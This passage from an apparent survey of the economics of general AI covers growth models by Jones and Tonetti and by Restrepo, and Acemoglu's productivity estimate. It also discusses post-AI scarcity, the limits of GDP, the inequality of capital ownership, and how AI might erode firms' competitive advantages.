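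Total factor productivity (TFP) then grows for two reasons:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers improvement in people's own abilities and everything else that raises productivity across all tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For US private business, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year, a capital share of 0.35 and a lead of 3.6 percentage points. Together these account for total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1.2 percent a year.

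To get these numbers, they needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade. No official series records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

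The baseline follows from this rate. When people have fewer tasks to do, each task gets more labour, so output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at their work. With σ at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3 percent, so the implied contribution from people getting better at their work is slightly negative.

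Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950 but had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, again because of Baumol's cost disease. The machines' products would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero, instead of the actual 42 percent, and further improvements would hardly have mattered.

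The result supports the bottleneck case well on one point, that better machines do little for long-run growth unless they also spread to new tasks. But the size of the effect depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If tasks went to machines at half the rate it estimated, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of past growth needs another explanation. The choice of σ also matters, though less. The lost share of growth is 57 percent at a σ of 0.1. At 0.5 it is 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

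In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and planned to improve it. The estimates also assume that firms automate the tasks with above-average labour costs first. That fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy, but nobody has tested the assumption on these data.

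### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper adds the feedback between output and research. New ideas also improve machines, so firms give them more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run this model forward with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

**AI as more of the same.** If machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. What happens later depends on the last tasks:

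- If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes.
- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year.

For about 75 years the three paths look almost the same, so someone in 2060 could not tell from GDP figures which one the economy was on.

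The 19 percent growth rate in the third case is surprisingly high for a scenario meant to continue the past, but it is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback between output and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.90, growth would approach 9 percent instead, and at 1 or above it would explode. The data are far too rough to distinguish between these values. The simulation does support the claim that growth would change slowly for several decades if automation continued as it has since 1950.

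The other simulation treats AI as a break with the past and assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti stress how long this takes even under such an extreme assumption. But the simulated economy starts out growing 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, because its machines improve like computers from the beginning. The date is therefore better read as about forty years after such progress begins. Growth of 6 to 10 percent a year would already be a major break with US history, long before any explosion.

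The dates changed considerably between versions. In the January slides, which made only one assumption about how fast machines improve, income became infinite after 178 years. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts it at about two centuries. The date around 2060 first appeared in the March paper, which added the computer-industry simulation. In Jones's May slides, growth in that simulation reached 13 percent in 2040, up from nearly 10 percent.

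Most of the shift came from adding a faster scenario, since the lower σ by itself slows growth. The slow simulation changed much less. Its gain over steady growth by 2060 was 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. The prediction of slow change over the next few decades is therefore fairly stable, provided the past pace of automation continues, an assumption the critics dispute.

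### Could AI remove the bottlenecks faster?

Coey, responding to the January version, argues that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because the tasks that hold back output are also the most expensive, so whoever automates them earns the most. In the model, by contrast, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together.

Firms have long had this incentive, because care, teaching and building have been getting more expensive relative to factory goods for generations. The 1.7 percent a year already includes whatever success they had in automating that work. Coey's argument would change the forecast only if AI made research into automating it more productive than before, as well as more profitable. That is plausible for mainly mental work and much less certain for physical work.

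Coey also suggests treating AI as a second kind of labour that grows through investment instead of births, which is close to the central argument for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's model partly treats AI this way already, because a machine that can do a task replaces people at it completely. But in the model, machines are good at some tasks and nearly useless at others, and the hard tasks are automated last. An AI worker that could learn any job about as well as a person would not have such a long tail of difficult tasks.

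Coey also points out that even if people kept the last tasks, machines could speed up growth by making people better at them. The model leaves this out because it treats each task as the work of either machines or people. A teacher with an AI assistant, for example, might manage more pupils or teach them more. If tools could steadily improve human work in this way, the bottlenecks would remain but slow growth less.

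Finally, the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that makes AI improve faster than other technologies. The network model of Davidson and colleagues can, but explosive growth in that model also depends on machines taking over tasks quickly enough. The two teams therefore disagree more about how fast weak links will disappear than about how they work.

The blog Bayesian Investor took up this question of speed in July 2026. It objects to the list of tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades:

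- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sports

The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these matter for growth, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger also says that about a decade ago AI systems began applying what they learn from one task to others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. This criticism is fair, since the data stop between 2017 and 2023.

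The blogger's forecast depends on robots that can do general physical work by about the end of the decade. The main evidence is that AI can complete ever longer tasks on a computer, together with some research on robot dexterity. That is a reasonable basis for expecting AI to take over cognitive work quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that robots will soon be able to wire a house. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since people still do most of the driving more than twenty years after the 2005 DARPA challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles. However, one slow case is not conclusive either, particularly if the same AI can now learn many physical skills at once.

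Bayesian Investor also claims that σ no longer matters once the weak links are something other than human labour. This is correct within the model, because output then depends on machines alone and investment can always build more of them. Real machines also need energy and materials, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The elasticity between machines and energy would then matter in the same way. But investment can expand the supply of energy, at least for a long time, while it cannot produce more workers.

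### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu reaches a low estimate by a different route, which does not depend on weak links at all. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, he starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that when part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity rises by the size of that part multiplied by the average saving:

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI automates × average cost saving

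Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or roughly 0.7 percent over ten years. He expects it to affect just under 5 percent of tasks in that time. Together, these figures imply an average cost saving of around 15 percent on those tasks.

The estimate is low mainly because it assumes AI will affect a small share of tasks. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the total gain could not exceed 5 percent over the decade, or about half a point a year. If AI affected 40 percent of tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 20 percent, or nearly 2 points a year. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated an effect of about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. Their calculation does not assume that general AI arrives.

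Acemoglu justifies the small share by looking only ten years ahead. He argues that most of the effects in that period must come from technologies that already existed in 2024 and improvements to them. He considers it basically impossible to predict with confidence what AI will do in twenty or thirty years.

The assumption was reasonable at the time but quickly became outdated. In May 2026 Jones cited Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model that did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. A high exam score doesn't necessarily lower a firm's costs, so Acemoglu could still be right about the savings. But AI can almost certainly do a larger share of tasks now than when he made his estimate.

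The formula also has no term for AI that makes discoveries or creates new products, and as an approximation it works best for small changes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites research by Coyle and Poquiz suggesting that national accounts may miss some of AI's benefits, such as better quality and saved time. Acemoglu's number is best treated as an estimate of how much AI close to its 2024 abilities would add to measured productivity. It isn't evidence against explosive growth from general AI, because he did not assume that general AI would exist.

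### What Jones grants

Jones accepts much of the case for explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls faster growth "distinctly possible" and expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He takes seriously the possibility that AI and robots will one day do every task a person can. In his simulations, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

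Jones doubts that all this will happen within a few years. People have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers of the early 1970s had, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also considers a less hopeful possibility, that electricity, engines and computers were each needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, and that AI will only do the same.

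Even if GDP growth stays modest, AI's benefits could be large. Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, points out that AI research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than faster growth.

Jones warns that the dangers may arrive quickly even if growth is gradual. Growth requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain of production, but an attacker has to break only one. An AI system with superhuman programming skill could let someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same system made the economy much richer.

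## What would stay scarce in an economy of abundance

Either explosive or gradual growth could lead to an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Some people expect such an economy to end scarcity for most purposes, a hope John Maynard Keynes expressed in a 1930 essay. Others expect scarcity to shift to things machines cannot make more of.

The argument that scarcity will end starts from the fact that nearly every price includes wages. The price of a chair covers the pay of the carpenter and of the people who built the saw and mined the iron for it. In a June 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell put capital's share of the price of American computers and electronics at only about half, counting the whole supply chain, with the rest going to labour.

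If machines could make machines and AI could do the design, the wages paid at every stage of production would disappear, and costs would fall towards those of energy and materials. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, so if everything else became free and resource prices stayed the same, an average good would cost about a twentieth of what it does today. In *The Abundance Paradox*, S. Yash Kalash describes the promise as prosperity that no longer needs constant human effort, but considers it only one possible outcome.

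Resource prices might rise, since more factories would compete for the same copper and building sites. A machine that is making chairs can't make other machines at the same time, so its time stays valuable as long as there is something else worth making. The value of machine time matters most for wages.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to output and pay once computing power, or compute, can do any job. For each kind of work:

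work done = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If α is 5 for bookkeeping, 10 units of compute do the work of two bookkeepers. Today α is infinite for many jobs, meaning no amount of compute would be enough. Restrepo assumes that general AI makes α finite for all of them and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, Q is a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines.

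Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, and supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work done by people and machines stays fixed, either output cannot keep growing or the price of that work soars. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, which he says includes the arts, hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Suppose nursing were a bottleneck and only people did it. As compute grew, everything else would become plentiful while the number of nurses stayed the same, so an extra nurse would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using compute for nursing, however much it took.

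Once that has happened everywhere, output takes a simple form:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that only people do adds a limited amount to output. Before general AI, more computers make each worker more valuable. Afterwards, total output is the sum of what people and computers produce, so it is linear in both.

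Take an economy of 100 workers in which one unit of compute can replace each worker and produces $50,000 a year:

| Units of compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50 percent |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10 percent |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1 percent |

If compute could do a worker's job for $50,000, no firm would pay the worker more than that. But firms would compete for workers up to that price, since hiring one would free the compute for other uses. People whose work takes more compute to replace would earn more. People doing supplementary work that machines have not taken over would earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

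As in most models of explosive growth, the labour share falls towards zero. To show how small people's part could become, Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all the computers that might one day exist. Even at the higher estimate for a brain, ten billion brains would total only 10^28 operations a second.

None of this requires a singularity. When Restrepo lets compute do research as well, output grows at a constant rate if compute does:

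growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies a β of about 3, so compute growing 20 percent a year would make output grow about 27 percent. But Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If firms instead spent a fixed share of output on more compute at a constant cost, the feedback behind explosive growth would return.

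### Why wages need not fall

In the example, pay stays the same while the labour share collapses. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before general AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the AI economy paid them less than they could earn there, they would leave, so competition keeps their pay at least that high.

Wages could also rise. If machine research makes each unit of compute more productive, a worker who saves a unit of compute also becomes more valuable. With compute growing 20 percent a year and β at 3, Restrepo's equations imply wage growth of almost 7 percent a year, even as labour's share of income disappears.

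The argument about the zone assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, a gap Restrepo acknowledges. People who farm without AI would still need land, and they would have to outbid anyone who wanted it for machines. Restrepo expects AI to ease such shortages, and he shows that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that would not help a worker who owns no land.

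The argument also covers only total wages, so some people could lose a great deal. Wages in each occupation change gradually if a shortage of compute holds back automation. But if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, an occupation's pay can drop suddenly when machines can do its last remaining task.

### What machines cannot multiply

Restrepo's main model leaves out land and other natural limits. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists energy, land, minerals, human attention and social position among the things that may stay scarce after general AI. They are scarce in different ways:

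- **Land.** Land in general is not very scarce. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land close to other people, or on a beautiful beach, is much harder to add to.
- **Minerals and energy.** Mining makes up only 1.2 percent of US GDP, but that share could rise if machines multiplied faster than mines. Energy would be scarce mainly in the first years of a boom.
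- **Attention.** Everyone has 24 hours a day. A free film still costs two hours, and many people would refuse to watch a dull one at any price.
- **Rank.** Only one person can win a race or run a company, however rich the country is.

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things whose value depends on other people not having them. *Positional economy*, an encyclopedia entry on his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, gives top jobs and front seats at the opera as examples. If two hundred families in a village want its twenty waterfront houses and every family's income rises tenfold, the same twenty families can still outbid the others, and the houses will cost about ten times as much.

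Hirsch also counted college education as a positional good, because employers began asking for degrees in jobs that had once required only high school. Timothy Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, objects that this definition is far too broad. A degree is partly positional, but students also learn things. AI tutors might one day teach everyone well, but high class rank would still be scarce.

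Competition can also use up abundance without making anyone better off. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell calls products such as weapons, marketing and legal services "contest goods". If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit do a hundred times as much legal work, each side's chance of winning may not change. Whether these goods would take up a growing share of income depends on how much an extra unit still helps when everyone already has a lot. In a war, for example, it might always be worth spending more to be slightly stronger than the enemy.

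### Services that people want from people

Restrepo's limit on wages holds only if a machine can replace the worker in every job at some price. He assumes, for example, that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in therapy. If customers would not accept a machine at any price, the limit would not apply.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects many customers to shift spending to what he calls the relational sector as AI makes other things cheap. In *What will be scarce?* he describes this sector as the goods and services where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and crafts.

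Part of his evidence is how spending changes with income. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, while price effects such as Baumol's cost disease explain about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

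In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, Imas also found that people would pay about twice as much for the same item after learning that others, chosen at random, could not buy it. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, he had people bid on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. In the debate hosted by Patel, Imas said the AI-made print gained nothing, which overstates the gap in the written result.

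The experiments show that some buyers care who made a thing, but they tested art, where this preference is most likely. A patient might care less about who reads a scan. Families' past spending on teaching children and nursing the sick cannot show how many would choose a person if a machine did the job better, since they have paid people partly because no machine could do it. Imas himself says that economists lack the demand data needed to predict the outcome.

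Trammell agrees that a mild preference for human work could in principle keep the labour share high. Someone with warehouses full of food, clothes and cars might prefer one concert ticket to twice as much of everything else. If machines only made more of the same things, people could end up spending nearly all their money on each other's performances.

He doubts this would happen, because technology also creates new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend everything on singers. Mongolians today spend almost nothing on singers, because they also buy cars, phones and many other goods that didn't exist then. The economist Joachim Hubmer found a similar pattern in recent US data. Richer households buy more labour-intensive goods, but the labour share has fallen as the country has grown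 richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

The time it takes to enjoy human services could also limit demand for them. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on machine-made entertainment, and if the alternatives became good enough, people might skip the concert even if it were free.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI but still deliver the news and support the patient, and Imas thinks many jobs have a similar human part. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level. His argument is a good reason to expect many people to have paid work for some time after machines can do most jobs. Trammell's case is stronger on the long-run labour share,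 because machines could keep inventing new goods while people have limited hours to sell.

### Why GDP would record abundance poorly

Real GDP is meant to measure changes in quantities after removing the effect of prices. It weights growth in each good's output by the good's share of spending, so a good that becomes very cheap can lose most of its weight as it becomes plentiful.

Suppose an economy produces only software and haircuts, 50 units of each at $1 a unit. The price of software then falls to one cent, while the price and number of haircuts stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, people use ten times as much software, or 500 units, but spend only $5 on it. Its share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. The measured growth depends on which prices statisticians use:

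| How statisticians value the goods | Real GDP afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| At the old prices | 5.5 |
| At the new prices | 1.09 |
| Geometric average of the two results | 2.4 |
| Updating the weights continually as the price falls | 1.8 |

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) combines weights from two adjacent years and links the yearly results, according to its *Chain-type indexes*. If the whole change happened in one year, this method would give the third figure. If it took decades, the result would be close to the fourth. Another hundredfold fall in the price of software would then add only 9 percent to GDP.

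This small gain may be correct, since people in the example get less and less from each extra unit of software, and GDP reflects that. Goods that are free from the start are a more serious problem because they never have any weight in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have developed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, which uses surveys to estimate how much money people would want for giving up such products.

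Another example in Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that a better survey would not solve everything. At first, food is the only good, and its supply grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows 1 percent a year. People are better off because they have music as well as all the food they would have had without it. But as music takes up more of their spending, GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Trammell concludes that the future with slower GDP growth may often be the better one. His examples prove that this can happen, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

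Falling prices can hide large growth in output, as the AI industry already shows. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) summarises work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who estimate that spending on AI computing is about $250 billion a year and that the amount of AI this buys, adjusted for quality, grows more than 2,000 percent a year. The blog mentions two causes, a threefold annual rise in computing capacity and a fall of two thirds in the compute needed for a given result. Together these give only about a ninefold increase, so the higher figure must include something else or be too high. The blog also points out that a twentyfold increase in the amount of AI does not make it twenty times as valuable to its users.

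### Who would own the abundance

If nearly all income went to the owners of compute and other capital, people would share in the abundance only through what they owned or what others gave them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that everyone has one brain, which limits how unequal income from work can be. Ownership of capital has no such limit, and they expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of other capital.

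Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

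If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid the same return, the Gini coefficient for income in the United States would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The actual figure could be higher than 0.75, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which are of little use for making robots or running AI. The gap would probably keep growing, since rich people save more and can invest in private companies closed to most savers. In the past, accumulating capital limited inequality by raising wages and lowering the return on capital, but this would stop once machines could replace workers.

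Redistribution could prevent poverty at a modest cost to the owners. If output per person grew fiftyfold, sharing 2 percent of it equally would give everyone today's average income. A family living on that payment could buy plenty of machine-made goods, but richer families would still outbid it for a house in the best location.

Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of capital, or a basic income paid for by taxes on capital. Imas worries that people who depend on a government payment would be at the mercy of whoever is in power. Owning shares would give them a firmer claim, but the government would have to choose which companies to include, and today's leading AI companies might not end up with the profits. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

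National policies like these would do little for countries that own few AI companies or data centres. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace those workers, leaving each country's income roughly proportional to the capital it already has.

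## The case that general AI would end established firms' advantages

If most income came to depend on owning capital, it would matter whether today's leading companies still earned the profits. Many of them earn more than their rivals partly because capable people are scarce and hard to organise. If general AI let anyone rent the same ability cheaply, these companies would lose that part of their advantage.

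Stuart suggests that general AI could automate complex cognitive work, weakening the "moats" that keep competitors out of whole industries and so increasing competition. Stuart advises firms to adapt. A firm's losses would depend on what protects it now.

### Expertise and know-how

A leading law firm can charge high fees partly because it employs people its rivals can't hire. General AI would weaken this advantage. Chatterji and colleagues write that each extra hour of genius-level work is expensive today, whereas with transformative AI the main expense would be a high fixed cost, such as training the model, and each extra hour would cost close to nothing. A small firm could then rent as much expertise as a large one.

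Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a less even result because someone still has to check what the machines produce. They expect average expertise to lose most of its value, while the few people who can reliably catch an AI system's mistakes become much more valuable and the firms that employ them keep an advantage. That advantage may not last, since general AI could presumably check work too. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers tend to miss the same mistakes as the systems they check.

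Firms also have know-how that nobody has written down. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, were trying to build a home bread machine, but the bread kept baking unevenly. X-raying the dough didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months training with a hotel's head baker, and the team needed another year to build the baker's stretching and twisting motion into the machine. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this slow transfer with AI, where one machine can gain what another has learned as soon as someone copies the model's weights, the numbers that store its skills.

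Copying would help an established firm too, since it could spread its best methods to every branch overnight and keep the weights secret. It would lose its advantage only if rivals' AI could work out the same methods independently, and Chatterji and colleagues leave open how long that would take. If it were quick, firms could have plenty of good ideas and earn little from any of them. A patent would still stop a rival from using an idea it had worked out independently, though AI might find ways around the patent. Chatterji and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that AI produces more good ideas than there are resources to turn into businesses, so that many firms face few direct competitors.

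### Scale

Large firms can spread fixed costs over many customers. Suppose the software, legal and accounting work behind an insurance business costs $20 million a year. That is $2 per customer for a firm with ten million customers and $200 for one with a hundred thousand. If AI did the same work for $200,000, the costs per customer would fall to 2 cents and $2, and the small firm could compete.

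Catalini and colleagues think the smallest workable firm could shrink to one person directing many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) makes a similar point about start-ups, but that point depends on powerful agents becoming widely available and continuing to get cheaper to run.

Cheap cognitive work by AI does much less to reduce the advantage of a large factory or delivery network. AI might also let big companies grow further. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the obstacles that stop firms from growing without limit seem to come from human nature and may not apply to AI. If AI agents made coordination much easier, one company could compete in a vast number of markets. An established firm might then compete with both small start-ups and giants from other industries.

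### Switching costs, data and networks

Customers often stay with a bank or software supplier because leaving is so much work. According to Corporate Board Member's *The Death Of Competitive Moats In The GenAI Era*, moving a company off SAP, a system for running its finances and operations, usually takes 18 to 36 months and millions of dollars in consulting fees. If leaving costs a customer $3 million, the supplier can charge up to $3 million more than an equally good rival without losing the customer. If AI agents cut that cost to $100,000, the supplier can charge at most $100,000 more.

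Catalini and colleagues consider this work well suited to agents because the results are easy to check. An agent can confirm that the data arrived and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one works. In *AI isn’t an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries*, Morningstar also rates advantages based on user habits as less reliable, though it left most companies' ratings unchanged. Some customers may not need a new supplier at all. Catalini points out in *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse* that companies have begun cloning software they used to buy.

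Suppliers can resist by blocking customers' agents from their systems. According to Catalini and colleagues, switching becomes easy if the law treats a customer's agent as the customer, but the supplier can refuse the agent access if the law treats it as automated traffic. Some ties would survive either way, such as those with business partners who refuse to move.

**Private data** protects a firm only if rivals need it. Catalini and colleagues expect finished work, such as contracts and computer code, to lose value as general models learn what good work looks like. But they expect records of mistakes to remain valuable, including a lawyer's corrections to a draft or an engineer's reasons for stopping a product launch. BCG's *Which companies capture value from AI* instead rates existing data as a fragile advantage and a continuing flow of new data as a durable one.

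The distinction between stock and flow seems more useful for general AI. A very capable system might reconstruct much of what a firm learned in the past, but it can't work out what customers bought this morning. McKinsey's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* gives Amazon's advertising business, which took in $68 billion in 2025, as an example of what such data can earn. That figure overstates the value of the data alone, because advertisers also pay to reach Amazon's shoppers, whom a rival with a copy of the data would not have.

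**Networks** are valuable because of who else uses them. A new marketplace used to struggle because buyers would not come without sellers, or sellers without buyers. Agents could fill it with digital goods, or help the owner of a holiday home list it on five sites at once. But activity is not the same as real participation, so Catalini and colleagues count only the verified part:

verified size = share of activity that is genuine × total activity

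A site with one million accounts, 90 percent of them genuine, has 900,000 real ones, while a new site with ten million accounts, 1 percent of them genuine, has only 100,000. General AI would make it easy to imitate a busy network, but replacing one whose users know that the others are real would be much harder.

### Brands and licences

A brand reassures buyers who cannot judge quality themselves. AI shopping agents could compare products on test results, which would make advertising less persuasive. But if AI floods a market with products that look good but sometimes fail, buyers will want a seller who can pay for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect this to favour established firms in finance, healthcare and aviation.

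Newer companies may be able to get the same trust through insurance. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks. Brands bought for status are safer, because even a perfect copy of a handbag may not impress other people the way the original does.

Licences are probably the protection that general AI would weaken least, because they depend on law rather than ability. An AI system that could do all of a bank's work would still need permission to take deposits. AI might make the application cheaper to prepare, but regulators would still demand audits and someone to hold responsible. Licensed firms could even gain. Many banks and insurers have struggled with outdated software, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI would let them modernise quickly without competing for scarce engineers.

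### A tool that everyone has

Jay Barney, who teaches strategy at the University of Utah, and Martin Reeves, chairman of the BCG Henderson Institute, argued in 2024 that AI would level competition even without becoming general. They expect generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, to remove an advantage more often than it creates one. They accept that early adopters gain an advantage for a while, but expect that advantage to disappear as it did with the steam engine and the personal computer.

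In the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives the example of several companies that ask a chatbot for seven ideas for new toothbrushes and all get roughly the same seven.

A lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to the firm and hard to copy. AI is valuable, but David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Barney argue in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that it is neither unique to one firm nor hard to copy. Researchers publish their methods, engineers change jobs, and models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) had come to perform as well as earlier ones with 70 billion.

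This argument is convincing when applied to firms that use AI, but much less so when applied to firms that supply it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, yet Wingate and colleagues list chip factories among the technologies that no longer give any company an advantage.

They also expect human creativity to keep setting firms apart, because the AI they describe is better at recombining existing ideas than at going beyond them. General AI could also invent, which would leave little room for this exception. Companies could then rent creativity too, so the argument would apply more widely than they claim. The toothbrush example would fit less well, though, because companies with different data and goals could get different inventions from the same AI.

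### Old workflows and squeezed margins

Chatterji and colleagues treat intelligence as one more input that firms rent at a competitive price, so using it brings no extra profit by itself. A firm can still gain for a time if it adapts to AI at lower cost than its rivals. If reorganising costs one firm $3 million and the others $5 million, the first can keep roughly the $2 million difference until the others catch up.

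Established firms may face higher costs than new firms in adapting to AI. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps from inputs to a finished product, arranged around human decisions. Any slow step can limit output, so they expect AI added to existing processes to help most near the end, where few steps remain. Larger gains require rebuilding the sequence, which takes skilled people away from work that earns money now and costs more in firms with more steps.

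A start-up can design its work around AI from the beginning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has speculated that one person could soon run a company worth a billion dollars. Chatterji and colleagues point out that competitors can also build anything a lone founder can build this way. A start-up that overcame an established firm's advantage would therefore not automatically gain a lasting one.

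Established firms could also adapt faster than they did to earlier technologies, because AI agents might do part of the reorganising. Large firms may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers. Chatterji and colleagues do not predict whether established or new firms would win. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will both strengthen established firms and create openings for new ones.

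Even firms that adapt well could lose profits to their AI suppliers and their customers. If only a few companies supply advanced AI, they can charge high prices even though an extra hour of machine work costs them almost nothing. Meanwhile, customers can use their own AI to search constantly for lower prices. A firm that sells a service for $100 and pays $20 for AI and $60 for everything else keeps $20. If the AI supplier raises its price to $30 and the firm cuts its own to $95 to match a rival its customers have found, it keeps only $5.

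Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when this work was published. It carries a statement that OpenAI did not support it and that it does not represent the company's position, but OpenAI sells the kind of intelligence it describes. The work's point about the squeeze from concentrated suppliers is unflattering to such a company. A more important limitation is that Chatterji and colleagues propose research questions and do not estimate the size of any of these effects. They also consider only "minimally transformative" AI, which is nearly free but cannot plan a whole economy. An AI that could do so might make firms unnecessary.

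### Why large gains can leave small profits

AI could create enormous value while the firms using it earn very little. A standard model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, shows how. Suppose customers spend a fixed amount S on a product each year, however many units that buys. Each of n identical firms pays c for every unit it makes, plus F a year to enter the market and stay in it.

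If one firm makes 1 percent more, total output rises by 1/n percent and the price falls by about the same percentage. An extra unit therefore brings in less than its price, because the firm also earns less on the units it was already selling. Firms expand until the extra income from one more unit equals its cost:

price × (1 − 1/n) = c

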